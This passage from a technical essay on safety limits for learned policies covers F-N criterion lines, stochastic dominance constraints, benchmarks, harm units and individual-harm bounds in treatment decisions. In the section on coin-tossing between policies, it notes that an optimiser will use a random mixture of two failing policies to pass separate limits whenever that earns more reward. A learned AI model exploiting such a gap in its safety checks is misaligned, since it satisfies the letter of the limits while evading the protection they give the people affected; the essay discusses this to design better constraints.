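Their first objection is that the worst ratio depends on only one point of the curve. Høj's slides, *F-N Criterion lines*, illustrate this with the line 0.01/n. A system with a single type of accident, exactly on the line, causes 0.01 expected deaths a year, whether it kills one person every 100 years or 100 people every 10,000 years. If a system's curve instead touches the line at every whole number of deaths up to 1,000, its expected deaths per year are the sum of its exceedance frequencies, 0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000), or about 0.075. Both systems have a worst ratio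 of 1, but the second kills 7.5 times as many people on average.

The second objection, which Evans and Verlander consider more serious, is inconsistency. They require that two tolerable systems be tolerable together, that two intolerable systems be intolerable together, and that two systems exactly at the limit be exactly at the limit together. A limit on expected disutility always meets these conditions, because both the disutilities and the limits can be added. For criterion lines, the limit for the combined system is the sum of the two lines.

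Suppose each system has the line 1/n. System 1 has 0.1 accidents a year that kill 10 people each, and system 2 has 0.01 accidents a year that kill 100 each. Both have a worst ratio of 1, since 0.1 × 10 = 1 and 0.01 × 100 = 1. The combined line is 2/n.

| Deaths in one accident | System 1 | System 2 | Combined | Line 2/n | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
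| 100 or more | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.50 |

The worst ratio of the combination is 0.55, well below the limit, although each system alone is at its limit and no accident has become rarer or milder. The combined ratio is lower because the systems reach their limits at different numbers of deaths. System 1 never kills 100 people, so its whole allowance for such accidents is available to system 2.

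Two systems that pass separately always pass together, because the sum of two curves below their lines is below the sum of the lines. But a combination can also pass when both of its systems fail separately. If both kinds of accident became 1.8 times as frequent, each system would be 80% over its limit, while the combination would have a ratio of 0.99 and pass.

Whether a site passes depends on what counts as one system. If the regulator applied the original line 1/n to the combined site, the ratio would be 1.1 and the site would fail. The Dutch rules had this difficulty. The Ministerie van VROM, then the Dutch environment ministry, reports that two advisory councils criticized the rules for applying the same reference value to a filling station for liquefied gas and to a large chemical complex with many installations. The councils also found the measure hard for officials to use, partly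 because it is a curve rather than a single number.

### Tossing a coin between two failing policies

The same thing can happen with a single randomised policy. The following example is original, not from Evans and Verlander. Suppose the probability of a cost of at least 10 may be at most 0.06, and that of a cost of at least 100 at most 0.006. Before each run, the robot tosses a fair coin to choose between policies A and B.

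| | P(C ≥ 10) | P(C ≥ 100) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | 0.06 | 0.006 | |
| Policy A | 0.10 | 0 | fails |
| Policy B | 0.01 | 0.01 | fails |
| Fair coin | 0.055 | 0.005 | passes |

Comparing the average of two curves with a line is the same as comparing their sum with twice the line, so this is Evans and Verlander's counterexample with a coin in place of a merger. A biased coin also passes if it lands on A between 40% and 55% of the time.

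Compared with A, the coin nearly halves the chance of an accident but introduces a 1 in 200 chance of a cost of 100. Compared with B, it halves the chance of the worst accident but makes an accident of some kind more than five times as likely. The mean cost is 1 in all three cases. If the disutility of a cost is its square, the expected disutility is 10 for A, 100 for B and 55 for the coin. Whatever the disutility function, no mixture of two policies has a lower expected disutility than the better of the two, so by this standard the coin is no safer than choosing the better policy.

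The timing of the toss also matters. If the operator tosses once and installs the selected policy on every robot, an inspector who arrives the next day will find that it fails.

The verdict is easier to defend when the two limits protect different things. Suppose everyone the robots injure goes to a local clinic, and the worst cases go on to a burns unit. Each limit reflects how many patients that facility can treat. Over thousands of runs, A would overwhelm the clinic and B would overwhelm the burns unit, but the mixture would overwhelm neither. Evans and Verlander's condition makes sense if the aim is to keep down one total harm, but there is little reason to impose it on two separate capacities.

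Apart from degenerate cases, only a limit on the expected value of some function of cost guarantees both that mixing two passing policies always gives a passing one and that mixing two failing policies always gives a failing one. With several independent limits, some mixtures will therefore pass even though the policies they combine fail.

This is a practical problem for learned policies, because an optimiser will use such a mixture whenever it earns more reward. The designer can prevent this by requiring every policy in the mixture to meet the limits on its own. This requirement lowers the reward somewhat, and it makes the optimisation harder because the limits then apply to each policy and not just to their average.

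### Ways to keep the line

One reply to Evans and Verlander is to use the line only for screening, so that a wrong verdict does less damage because a person still has to examine the case. HSE's inspectors used estimates of multi-death risk to decide how detailed an operator's own analysis had to be, and the Dutch reference values were one item in a list of things to discuss. This defence is weak for automated training, where the line is the whole rule and the optimiser may move right up to it.

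Another reply is to set one line for a whole portfolio and derive the local limits from it. TU Delft describes a proposal by a Dutch advisory committee on flood defences that starts from the number of deaths an activity causes nationally in a year. The expected number plus three standard deviations may not exceed 100β, where β is a policy factor that is smaller for risks people do not choose. Suppose there are M independent sites, each with a small probability p of an accident that kills n people. The standard deviation of the national total is then about n√(Mp). For rare accidents this is much larger than the expected number, so the rule is roughly:

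3n√(Mp) ≤ 100β, or p ≤ (100β / 3√M)² / n²

This is a limit line with a slope of 2. With 1,000 sites and β = 0.03, the constant is 0.001, which gives the Dutch line for chemical sites. If the number of sites doubles, the permitted frequency at each site halves.

A learned policy needs the same adjustment, because an operator can copy it onto any number of machines. TU Delft gives the example of a car with a technical fault that kills one person per 100,000 cars each year. With 1,000 cars, that is one death a century, but with 10 million it is 100 deaths a year. A portfolio line also removes the conflict between separate and combined verdicts, if only the combined verdict counts. However, the operator of the whole portfolio can still mix two failing policies by coin toss.

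A third option is to combine the line with a limit on expected harm. HSE moved in this direction when it made expected deaths the preferred measure in its guidance, after research questioned giving large accidents extra mathematical weight. In the coin example, a mean-cost limit of 0.6 would exclude A, B and the mixture. However, it would also make the line unnecessary, because Markov's inequality would then guarantee a probability of at most 0.06 for a cost of 10 or more, and at most 0.006 for a cost of 100 or more. A line adds a restriction to a limit on the mean only if it is lower than Markov's bound somewhere, as a line with a steeper slope eventually is.

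Steep slopes can imply implausibly high values for large accidents. Høj's slides show that a slope of α corresponds to a disutility proportional to n^α, where n is the number of deaths. If one death counts as 7 million Swiss francs, a slope of 2 values an accident with 1,000 deaths at 7 trillion francs. A slope of 3 values it at 7,000 trillion, while the whole world produces less than 100 trillion a year. Høj recommends working out the indirect consequences of large accidents explicitly instead of representing them with a slope. This is good advice when those consequences can be estimated. When they can't, a regulator may still have grounds for a ceiling on one particular kind of disaster, and a line can set that ceiling without assigning the disaster a monetary value.

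### Proposals for AI

Recent proposals for limiting the risks of AI mostly use a single number or a proxy for risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that current thresholds for the most capable models use capabilities as a proxy and don't specify how likely or severe the harm may be. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) calls for public deliberation to set an acceptable failure rate for high-risk kinds of AI system, comparable to 10⁻⁹ in aviation.

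*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) bases its thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons on expected harm. For each type of attack, it multiplies the number of attempts per year, the probability of success and the harm per success, then adds up the increases that AI causes. A thousand attacks that each do $1 million of damage therefore count the same as one that does $1 billion. The paper also cites laws in California and New York that define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Unlike HSE's criterion for 50 deaths, this definition sets no maximum probability for harm of that size.

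*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) comes closest to a limit line. It aims eventually to express risk tolerance as probability times severity, but in the short term it would describe harms of a given severity as scenarios and give each scenario a probability. Several such scenarios, ordered by severity, would form a rough limit line if each probability covered all harms at least as severe as its scenario.

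Other work estimates distributions of harm without limiting them. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) simulates nine kinds of AI-assisted cyberattack. It produces a distribution for each that reflects the experts' uncertainty, but expresses overall risk as expected annual damage. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts how probable each level of harm is over five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Adding up their answers from the worst level down would give an exceedance curve for each risk. A regulator could compare each curve with a limit line, but would first have to decide how to weigh deaths against harms such as voter suppression, a comparison the study calls difficult.

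## Being at least as safe as a benchmark at every level

A limit line requires someone to choose a permitted frequency for every size of accident. A benchmark, usually the policy in use today, removes most of that work, because its cost distribution already gives a frequency for each size. With C for the new policy's cost and Y for the benchmark's, the new policy dominates the benchmark at first order if

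P(C ≥ x) ≤ P(Y ≥ x) for every x

This is the same as requiring every cost quantile to be no higher than the benchmark's. Second-order dominance is a weaker requirement, which compares CVaR instead of quantiles:

CVaR(α, C) ≤ CVaR(α, Y) for every α from 0 up to, but not including, 1

Because CVaR is an average of quantiles, a policy that dominates at first order also dominates at second order.

Papers on dominance differ in their sign conventions. Most come from finance, where outcomes are returns and higher is better. Insurance papers use losses, call second-order dominance the increasing convex order or the stop-loss order, and describe the safer loss as smaller in that order. Some papers use "expected shortfall" to mean the average amount by which a return falls below a target, rather than CVaR. Here, higher cost is always worse and the safer policy dominates.

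Everyone whose disutility rises with cost will accept a first-order improvement. If we draw a random number between 0 and 1 and give each policy its cost at that quantile, the new policy's cost is never higher than the benchmark's, so its disutility is never higher either. The converse also holds. Someone who cares only whether the cost reaches x has an expected disutility of P(C ≥ x), so a policy acceptable to all such people, one for each x, must have an exceedance curve that is nowhere higher than the benchmark's.

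### Four forms of second-order dominance

The expected excess over a level η is E(C − η)+, where the plus sign means negative values count as zero. It equals the area under the exceedance curve to the right of η. Insurers call it the stop-loss premium, the average payout on a contract that covers only the part of a loss above η.

If both costs have finite means, the following conditions are equivalent:

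- The expected excess E(C − η)+ is no higher than E(Y − η)+ for every η.
- CVaR is no higher at every level.
- The expected disutility E[v(C)] is no higher than E[v(Y)] for every increasing convex v.
- Every spectral risk measure is no higher.

**Expected excess and CVaR.** Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula gives CVaR(α, C) as the minimum over c of c + E(C − c)+/(1 − α). If the expected excess is no higher for every c, the minimum is no higher either. For the other direction, setting c = η in the formula and rearranging gives

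(1 − α)(CVaR(α, C) − η) ≤ E(C − η)+

with equality when α = P(C ≤ η). At that α, the new policy's expected excess equals the left-hand side. Replacing C with Y on the left can only raise it, since the benchmark's CVaR is at least as high, and the result is still at most E(Y − η)+. If P(C ≤ η) = 1, the new policy's expected excess is zero and there is nothing to prove.

**Expected disutility.** The function (C − η)+ is itself increasing and convex, so a policy that satisfies every such disutility satisfies every limit on expected excess. The converse uses a formula that Cheung, Dhaene and colleagues (2013), in *Ordered random vectors and equality in distribution*, prove for smooth functions. For costs that are never negative, it becomes:

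E[v(C)] = v(0) + v′(0) E[C] + ∫ v″(K) E(C − K)+ dK, with K running from 0 to infinity

Since v is increasing and convex, v′(0) ≥ 0 and v″ ≥ 0. Apart from a constant, expected disutility is therefore a sum of expected excesses with non-negative weights, so lowering all the excesses cannot raise the sum. For v(C) = C², the weight is 2 at every K. Policy A has C = 10 with probability 0.10, so its expected excess over K is 0.10 × (10 − K) up to K = 10. The weighted integral is 10, the same score as before. A limiting argument extends the result to functions with kinks.

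**Spectral measures.** CVaR is a spectral measure, so one direction is immediate. For the other, Cheung and colleagues prove a matching formula, which in terms of the weights φ is:

ρ(C) = φ(0) E[C] + ∫ (1 − p) φ′(p) CVaR(p, C) dp, with p running from 0 to 1

The weights φ(p) of a spectral measure never decrease as the level p rises, so φ′ ≥ 0 and the measure is a sum of CVaRs with non-negative weights. With φ(p) = 2p, levels up to 0.9 contribute 1.8 for policy A and higher levels contribute 0.1, which again gives 1.90.

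### Who agrees with the verdict

A single second-order dominance constraint satisfies every risk-averse decision maker, so the designer does not need to know which one is right. *Simple geometric proof that comonotonic risks have the convex-largest sum* describes this order as the common preference of all risk-averse decision makers. The constraint also satisfies the cautious agents in Buchak's theory if their disutility is increasing and convex and their risk function is convex. Applying such a disutility to both costs preserves second-order dominance, and every spectral measure then ranks the transformed costs the same way. Pettigrew and Buchak could therefore accept the same constraint without resolving their disagreement.

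Some judges still disagree because their disutility is not convex. For example, disutility levels off for a company whose liability is capped at a fixed sum, and for a manager who counts accidents but ignores their size. First-order dominance would satisfy both, but it is much harder to achieve.

Policies A and B show the difference. Their exceedance curves cross, so neither dominates at first order, but their expected excesses do not cross:

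| Level η | Policy A: E(C − η)+ | Policy B: E(C − η)+ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

A therefore dominates B at second order. Between costs of 10 and 100, B's exceedance curve has 90 × 0.01 = 0.9 more area than A's. Below 10, A's curve has 10 × 0.09 = 0.9 more area than B's. Second-order dominance allows a policy to cause more mild harm if it removes at least as much expected harm at higher costs, but not the reverse. The manager who counts accidents still prefers B, which has a tenth as many.

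A and B have the same mean, but no risk-averse judge with strictly convex disutility is indifferent between them. Cheung and colleagues show that if one cost dominates another at second order, their means are equal, and at least one such judge is indifferent between them, then the two costs have the same distribution.

### Checking only a few levels

Dominance must hold at infinitely many levels, but if the benchmark has finitely many possible costs, it is enough to check those. The benchmark's expected excess, plotted against η, is made of straight segments that meet at its possible costs. The new policy's expected excess is convex, so if it is on or below a segment at both ends, it is also on or below it in between. Below the benchmark's lowest cost, the benchmark's expected excess rises by one unit for each unit that η falls. No expected excess can rise faster, so the new policy's stays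 on or below it there too. At the benchmark's highest cost, the benchmark's expected excess is zero, so the new policy's must also be zero, which means the new policy's cost must never exceed that value.

With policy B as the benchmark, the only costs to check are 0 and 100. A policy with non-negative costs dominates B at second order if its mean cost is at most 1 and it never costs more than 100.

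First-order dominance also needs only finitely many checks. The benchmark's exceedance curve is a staircase that drops only at the benchmark's possible costs, so it is enough to check that P(C > y) ≤ P(Y > y) at each of those costs y.

The same shortcut does not work for CVaR. Comparing CVaR only at the probability levels where the benchmark's distribution function has its steps is not enough, contrary to a remark in *Higher-Order Stochastic Dominance Constraints in Optimization* (Lakshmanan, Pichler and Kopa, 2025). Suppose the benchmark's harm is 5 or 15 with equal probability, and the new policy's harm is 0 with probability 1/4, 10 with probability 1/4 and 15 with probability 1/2. At the benchmark's levels, CVaR is the mean, which is 10 for both, and the average of the worst half, which is 15 for both. But over the worst three-quarters of outcomes, the benchmark averages 11.7 and the new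 policy 13.3, so the new policy does not dominate. Comparing CVaR at the steps of the *new policy's* distribution function is enough, but these steps move whenever the policy changes. The counterexample does not affect the paper's general theorem, in which the levels depend on both distributions.

Second-order dominance is easy to check when the new policy and the benchmark each have a sample of N equally weighted costs. The new policy's sample dominates if, for every k from 1 to N, the sum of its k worst costs is no higher than the sum of the benchmark's k worst costs.

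### The best policy that dominates

In *Optimization with stochastic dominance constraints*, Dentcheva and Ruszczyński (2004) introduced dominance as a constraint in an optimisation problem. For a benchmark with possible costs y₁, …, yₘ, the second-order version is:

maximise E[R] subject to E(C − yᵢ)+ ≤ E(Y − yᵢ)+ for i = 1, …, m

As an example, suppose an old robot causes a cost of 20 on 3% of runs and 100 on 0.2%. The operator can replace it with policy A, which earns a reward of 10, policy B, which earns 12, an idle robot, which earns nothing and harms no one, or any random mixture of these. The old robot's expected excess is 0.8 at a level of 0, 0.16 at 20 and zero at 100. The best mixtures are:

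| Requirement | Share of A | Share of B | Idle | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cost no higher | 0% | 80% | 20% | 9.6 |
| Second-order dominance | 60% | 20% | 20% | 8.4 |
| First-order dominance | 30% | 20% | 50% | 5.4 |

A limit on the mean alone allows four times as many of the worst accidents as the old robot caused. Second-order dominance prevents this but allows more small accidents. First-order dominance prevents both increases, but the robot spends half its time idle.

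To solve a constrained problem, optimisers often attach a price to each constraint, called a Lagrange multiplier, and subtract the priced violations from the objective. Here each constraint has a price μᵢ ≥ 0, and the objective becomes:

E[R] − Σ μᵢ [E(C − yᵢ)+ − E(Y − yᵢ)+]

The function v(c) = Σ μᵢ (c − yᵢ)+ is increasing and convex, and the objective is E[R] − E[v(C)] + E[v(Y)]. The multipliers μᵢ therefore define a disutility function. Dentcheva and Ruszczyński proved the general result for returns, where the multiplier is a non-decreasing concave utility function.

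In the robot example, the multipliers are 10 at a level of 0 and 2.5 at a level of 20, so the disutility is v(c) = 10c + 2.5(c − 20)+. Each unit of harm up to 20 offsets 10 units of reward, and each unit above 20 offsets 12.5. A's reward and expected disutility are both 10, and B's are both 12. The operator is therefore indifferent between all the options, and the constraints determine the share of each.

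This partly answers the objection that expected disutility is already a good enough measure. The benchmark and the available policies produced a disutility function, so the operator did not have to state one. However, this function does not estimate how bad the harm is. If B's reward rose from 12 to 13, the penalty for harm above 20 would rise from 12.5 to 13.75, although nobody would be hurt more than before.

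### Making the calculation practical

The table was easy to compute because mixing policies at random also mixes their distributions, which makes every constraint linear. Changing portfolio weights or controller settings instead changes the harm in each scenario. Suppose wet and dry weather are equally likely. One robot setting causes 10 units of harm in the wet and none in the dry, and another does the reverse. A setting halfway between them causes 5 units in both. If the benchmark causes 10 units half the time and none otherwise, both original settings dominate it at first order. The halfway setting always causes some harm, so it dominates only at second order.

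The set of acceptable settings can therefore have gaps under first-order dominance. *Valid Inequalities and Restrictions for Stochastic Programming Problems* (2006) describes such problems as potentially hard for this reason, and uses a mixed-integer program, in which some variables must be 0 or 1. A designer can build one by adding a variable for each pair of a scenario and a benchmark cost, equal to 1 if the scenario's cost exceeds the benchmark cost. For each benchmark cost, the average of these variables across scenarios must not exceed the benchmark's probability of exceeding that cost. For second-order dominance, the added variables measure how far each scenario's cost exceeds each benchmark cost, and can take any non-negative value. If costs are linear in the settings, this gives an ordinary linear program.

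Both versions grow quickly. A thousand scenarios and a thousand benchmark costs need a million extra variables. Dai, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Optimize with Stochastic Dominance Constraints*, a different group from the Dai and colleagues who introduced Safe RLHF, put the memory of the linear program at the square of the number of samples and its computing time at up to the cube. Their own method, light-SD, needs memory proportional to the number of samples and only slightly more than proportional time for each step. In terms of costs, it repeats these steps:

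1. Draw a batch of costs from the current policy and from the benchmark.
2. Find the levels at which the policy's expected excess is too high.
3. Build a disutility function that penalises cost above those levels.
4. Adjust the policy to increase reward minus expected disutility.

Dai and colleagues prove that the second-order version converges if the objective and the outcomes are concave in the decision variables, which they generally aren't with neural networks. The weights in their disutility functions also sum to one, which limits how strongly the functions can penalise harm. In the robot example, the exact weights sum to 12.5. With weights that sum to one, B would keep at least 11 of its 12 units of reward, and the method would choose B on every run. Dividing all rewards by a large enough number would solve this, but the user would have to find that number.

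They tested light-SD on a portfolio of eight assets with 22 years of returns, with an equal split as the benchmark. The benchmark returned 10.6% a year on average. The best portfolio that dominates it at second order returns 11.00%, but the best that dominates it at first order returns only 10.65%. The method found the second-order solution exactly. For first order, it came within 0.19% of the best return but broke the constraint at about 5% of the levels checked. That may be tolerable in a portfolio, but a safety limit might be broken at the levels that matter. Lakshmanan and colleagues, who extend the finite checks to weaker kinds of dominance, also observe that dominating outcomes are often hard to find.

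Enforcing the constraints with Lagrange multipliers can also fail, because the standard theory requires at least one policy that satisfies every constraint with room to spare (the Slater condition). Dominance constraints violate this condition, as Sun, Xu and colleagues (2013) explain in *Exact penalization, level function method, and modified cutting-plane method for stochastic programs*. When the threshold is the benchmark's greatest harm, the benchmark's expected harm above it is zero. No policy can go below zero, so none can satisfy that constraint with room to spare.

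Sun and colleagues describe two common remedies, both of which weaken protection where it may matter most. The first checks only a limited range of levels. If the operator stopped checking at 20, the old robot's replacement could cause a cost of 1,620 once in 10,000 runs and still pass, although the old robot never caused more than 100. The second allows a small slack at every level. With a slack of 0.01, a policy that otherwise matches the benchmark may cause a cost of 10,000 once in a million runs. Sun and colleagues avoid both remedies by rewriting the constraint so that its left-hand side can fall below zero. The new constraint satisfies the Slater condition if some policy dominates the benchmark at first order and its cost is always lower than the benchmark's worst outcome.

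### Policies that cannot be compared

Dominance is a partial order, so for many pairs of policies neither dominates the other. Suppose policy A's accident probability rose from 10% to 11%. Its mean cost would rise from 1 to 1.1, and it would no longer dominate B at second order. An operator already using B would then have to keep it, even though it brings down shelves, because A scuffs slightly too many door frames.

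One reply is that a limit doesn't need a full ranking, since the reward can rank the policies that pass. And when the limit rejects a switch, there is a real disagreement, because at least one risk-averse judge objects. In this case, the judge who cares only about the mean objects. This defence is reasonable if the current policy is tolerable. If it isn't, giving every risk-averse judge a veto makes a bad policy harder to replace.

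*On partial stochastic comparisons based on tail values at risk* (2024) studies an order that allows fewer vetoes because it compares CVaR only from a chosen level upwards. When that level is 0, the order is the same as second-order dominance. When it is 0.9, the version of A with an 11% accident rate does dominate B, because A's CVaR is 10 throughout that range and B's is at least 10. This relaxation overrules only judges who give weight to the best 90% of outcomes and stays strict about the far tail, which is usually the right trade-off for safety.

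Cen and colleagues object to using a fixed benchmark. If two policies both dominate it and earn the same expected reward, they are equally good solutions to the constrained problem, even if one dominates the other. Cen and colleagues instead look for a policy that no other policy dominates by more than a small margin. Their algorithm uses the current policy as the benchmark and searches for one that is better by that margin at every level in a chosen range. If it finds one, that policy becomes the new benchmark; otherwise, the algorithm stops.

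The method was tested on a simulated walk along a cliff edge, where random slips make the short route riskier than a detour. The task was adjusted to give both routes similar expected returns. The method had a mean return of 0.484 and a standard method had 0.479, but the standard method's policy fell more often.

The test favoured dominance because the risky route's mean was no better. In general, being undominated is a weak guarantee. One policy can second-order dominate another in returns only if its mean return is at least as high, so no policy can dominate the one with the highest mean return, however bad that policy's worst outcomes are. Comparing policies with a fixed benchmark at least excludes those more dangerous than the benchmark.

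### A crossing in the far tail

Suppose the benchmark is policy B and a new robot has a cost of 101 once in a million runs and zero otherwise. The robot's mean cost is about a ten-thousandth of B's, but it does not dominate B at either order, because B's cost never exceeds 100. The judge who vetoes the robot cares only about costs above 100.

The problem is worse when the benchmark comes from data. The highest recorded cost becomes an absolute limit, and a longer record makes that limit looser because there was more time for something bad to happen.

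The new robot still fails under higher orders of dominance. Third-order dominance compares the average *squared* excess over each level, and Lakshmanan and colleagues note that the condition becomes less restrictive as the order rises. But the benchmark's average squared excess over its own worst cost is zero, so the new robot's must be zero at that level too. In the limit of infinite order, only the worst possible costs matter, and the new robot also fails that comparison.

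Almost dominance, a relaxation from finance, does help. Its first-order form allows the new policy's exceedance curve to rise above the benchmark's, as long as the area where it does is at most a small fraction ε of the total area between the curves. For the new robot, the actual fraction is about one in a million. A policy that meets this condition is acceptable to everyone whose disutility rises at most 1/ε − 1 times as fast where it is steepest as where it is flattest. For ε = 0.001, the largest allowed ratio is 999.

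As that condition shows, the relaxation gives up some protection against rare catastrophes. With ε = 0.001 and B as the benchmark, an otherwise harmless policy is allowed to cause one million units of harm once in a billion runs. A judge who considers each unit of harm in a catastrophe thousands of times worse than a unit of minor harm could reasonably reject such a policy. A designer who wants to ignore harmless crossings but not catastrophic ones can combine almost dominance with a separate limit on the probability of extreme harm.

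### Choosing the benchmark

Dominance guarantees only that the new policy is no more harmful than the benchmark, so a bad benchmark permits bad policies. B is a poor benchmark at second order, because any policy with non-negative costs, a mean of 1 and a maximum of 100 is acceptable. Chittepu and colleagues' benchmark, the language model before safety training, has the same limitation, because a model that dominates it may still be too harmful to release.

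The designer can require more safety by making the benchmark stricter. For example, the new policy might have to dominate a distribution in which each harm the old robot caused is half as large, or one in which each accident is half as likely. The designer can also invent a benchmark. Any limit line that starts at 1 and falls to zero is, apart from details at its jumps, the exceedance curve of some imaginary policy, so dominating that policy at first order is the same as staying on or below the line. Second-order dominance over the same policy gives a looser limit that permits extra mild harm in exchange for a reduction in severe harm. Whether the benchmark is made stricter or invented, the designer is again choosing the numbers, which using a benchmark was supposed to avoid.

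A stricter benchmark also makes it more likely that no policy qualifies. Xu and Liesiö (2025) note that models of this kind assume that some feasible solution dominates the benchmark. This assumption always holds when the benchmark is the current policy and conditions are the same, because every policy dominates itself. It can fail for an invented benchmark, or for a real one if conditions have changed. For example, if the old robot worked only in daylight and its replacement must also work at night, even an exact copy of the old robot may not dominate the old record.

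If no policy is at least as safe as the benchmark at every level, the optimiser can look for the one that comes closest, for instance by minimising the largest amount by which its expected excess exceeds the benchmark's at any level. The operator can then see where the policy falls short and by how much. The policy is still not safe enough, so the operator may have to keep the old one, change the task or leave the robot switched off.

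## Which distribution: steps, episodes, people and kinds of harm

Limiting a risk profile requires choosing the unit over which to measure harm. So far the unit has usually been one run of a robot, but it could also be a single action, a year of operation or a person whom the policy affects. The choice can change which policies pass a limit.

### Steps and episodes

Suppose a robot works in episodes of 100 steps, and 1% of all steps cause 1 unit of harm while the rest cause none. The harmful steps might be independent, as when the robot occasionally brushes against something. Or they might be clustered, as when a sensor breaks in one episode out of a hundred and the robot causes harm at every step of that episode.

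| | Independent failures | Clustered failures |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that cost 1 | 1% | 1% |
| Mean cost per episode | 1 | 1 |
| Episodes with any cost | 63% | 1% |
| Episodes that cost 5 or more | 0.3% | 1% |
| Average of the worst 1% of episodes | 4.4 | 100 |

The two robots have the same step profile, so any limit on that profile either admits both or excludes both. Limiting episodes with harm of 5 or more to 0.5% would admit the first robot and exclude the second, which has the same episode profile as policy B.

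The step profile does give an upper bound on how bad episodes can be. An episode's total cost is the average of T numbers, where T is the number of steps and each number is T times the cost of one step. A convex disutility v of an average is never more than the average of the disutilities (Jensen's inequality), so

E[v(c₁ + … + c_T)] ≤ (1/T) × Σ E[v(T × c_t)]

An episode's total cost therefore always dominates, at second order, T times the cost of a randomly chosen step. In the example, T times the step cost is 100 with probability 0.01, the same distribution as in the clustered case. A designer who has only step data can thus assume that every failure lasts a whole episode. This assumption is safe but very strict. For the robot with independent failures, it overstates the average cost of the worst 1% of episodes more than twentyfold.

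The same problem arises with larger units. A software fault may stop every robot in a fleet on the same day, and a profile of single runs would not show that they stopped together. A sensible unit covers all the harms that add up for whoever bears them. A hospital worker's radiation dose accumulates over years, so a limit on the dose per shift is not enough.

### People: outcomes and changes

When a policy makes decisions about people, there are two distributions to consider. One is the distribution of outcomes across the population. The other is the distribution of changes, where each change is the difference between a person's outcome under the new policy and the outcome that person would have had under the old one.

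Suppose 60% of patients recover with a treatment and 50% recover without it. If failing to recover has a cost of 1, treating everyone dominates treating no one at first order. Now let h be the share of patients whom the treatment harms, meaning that they would recover only if left untreated. The two recovery rates then determine the rest of the table:

| | Recovers if treated | Does not recover if treated |
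|---|---|---|
| **Recovers if untreated** | 0.5 − h | h |
| **Does not recover if untreated** | 0.1 + h | 0.4 − h |

No share can be negative, so h can be anything from 0, where the treatment helps 10% of patients and harms nobody, to 0.4, where it helps 50% and harms 40%.

No experiment, however large, can distinguish these cases, because each patient is either treated or not. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, proves that the share harmed can be determined from data on yes-or-no outcomes only in degenerate cases, where for nearly every type of patient the two policies make the same decision or one of the two outcomes is certain.

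Dominance does not rule out individual harm either. The earlier argument for why everyone accepts a first-order improvement paired the two policies' costs at the same quantile, which corresponds to h = 0. But patients may change rank when the policy changes.

Knowing more about the patients narrows the range. Suppose they come in two equally common types:

| | Recovery if treated | Recovery if untreated | Share harmed |
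|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.10 to 0.20 |
| Type 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 to 0.10 |
| Everyone | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.05 to 0.15 |

For each type, the share harmed is at least the fall in the recovery rate, if there is one. It is at most the recovery rate without treatment or the failure rate with it, whichever is smaller. Averaging the lower bounds over the types shows that the treatment harms at least 5% of patients.

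Kallus applied such bounds to an experiment with job-seekers in France, who received standard benefits, public counselling or private counselling. Moving from private to public counselling slightly raised the average chance of finding work within six months. The data were consistent with the move harming no one until information about the job-seekers was included. The lower bound was then above zero even after allowing for sampling error, so the move must have harmed some people.

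For outcomes with more than two values, Kallus bounds the probability of a change larger than a given size. Calculating this bound for every size gives a curve that the exceedance curve of individual losses cannot rise above. An analyst can compare the bounding curve with a limit line, but this test may be stricter than necessary for any real population, because different populations may attain the bound at different sizes.

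### Whether individual harm should count

Mueller and Pearl devised a much-debated example in which a treatment lowers the death rate by 28 percentage points among both women and men. It saves 28% of the women and harms none, but it saves 49% of the men and kills another 21% who would otherwise have survived. Someone who looks only at outcomes will treat both groups alike, while someone who thinks causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one may hesitate to treat the men.

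In *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions*, Scauda, Freidling and Zhao (2026) find this very hard to resolve for an individual patient, but think women should clearly come first if there is not enough treatment for everyone.

The example can give exact shares because Mueller and Pearl add non-experimental data to the experiment. *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) proves that whenever data give an exact, positive probability of harm, a doctor who knows whether a patient would have chosen the treatment can also tell either that it cannot harm this patient or that it cannot help. The doctor can then treat only the patients it cannot harm. The dilemma therefore remains only when the data give a range for the share harmed, as they usually do.

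A cautious regulator could assume the top of the range, but this can sacrifice much of the treatment's benefit. If 60% of patients recover with treatment and 50% without it, treating everyone could harm up to 40%. With no information about patient types and a limit of 10% on the share harmed, the policy may then treat only a quarter of patients, because 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10. Recovery rises from 50% to 52.5% instead of 60%, although the treatment may harm nobody. The regulator could instead assume that the two outcomes are not negatively correlated, meaning that patients who would recover untreated are at least as likely as others to recover when treated. The experiment cannot test this assumption, but if it holds, treating everyone would harm at most 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of patients, so the policy may treat half of them.

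Scauda and colleagues derive the best way to use a limited allowance of harm. For yes-or-no outcomes, the policy ranks groups by the gain from treatment divided by the worst-case harm, and treats them in that order, highest first, until the allowance runs out. In their numerical example, the best treatment raises one group's success rate from 0.15 to 0.65 and another's from 0.55 to 0.95. The first group gains more (0.50 against 0.40), but its worst-case harm is also higher (0.15 against 0.05). The ratios are 3.3 and 8, so the policy treats the second group first.

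### Conformal policy learning

Scauda and colleagues take the success rates as known. Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, instead start from a finite set of data and guarantee, for a new person and a chosen limit α, that

P(the policy treats the person, who would have done better untreated) ≤ α

With α = 0.025, the expected number of people harmed is at most 25 in every thousand the policy makes decisions about, whether or not it treats them. The probability of harm is also an average over the data sets from which the policy might have been learned, so a particular learned policy can exceed the limit.

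The method frames each decision as a test of the hypothesis that treatment would harm this person. A p-value measures the evidence against that hypothesis, with smaller values meaning stronger evidence, and the policy treats the person only when p ≤ α.

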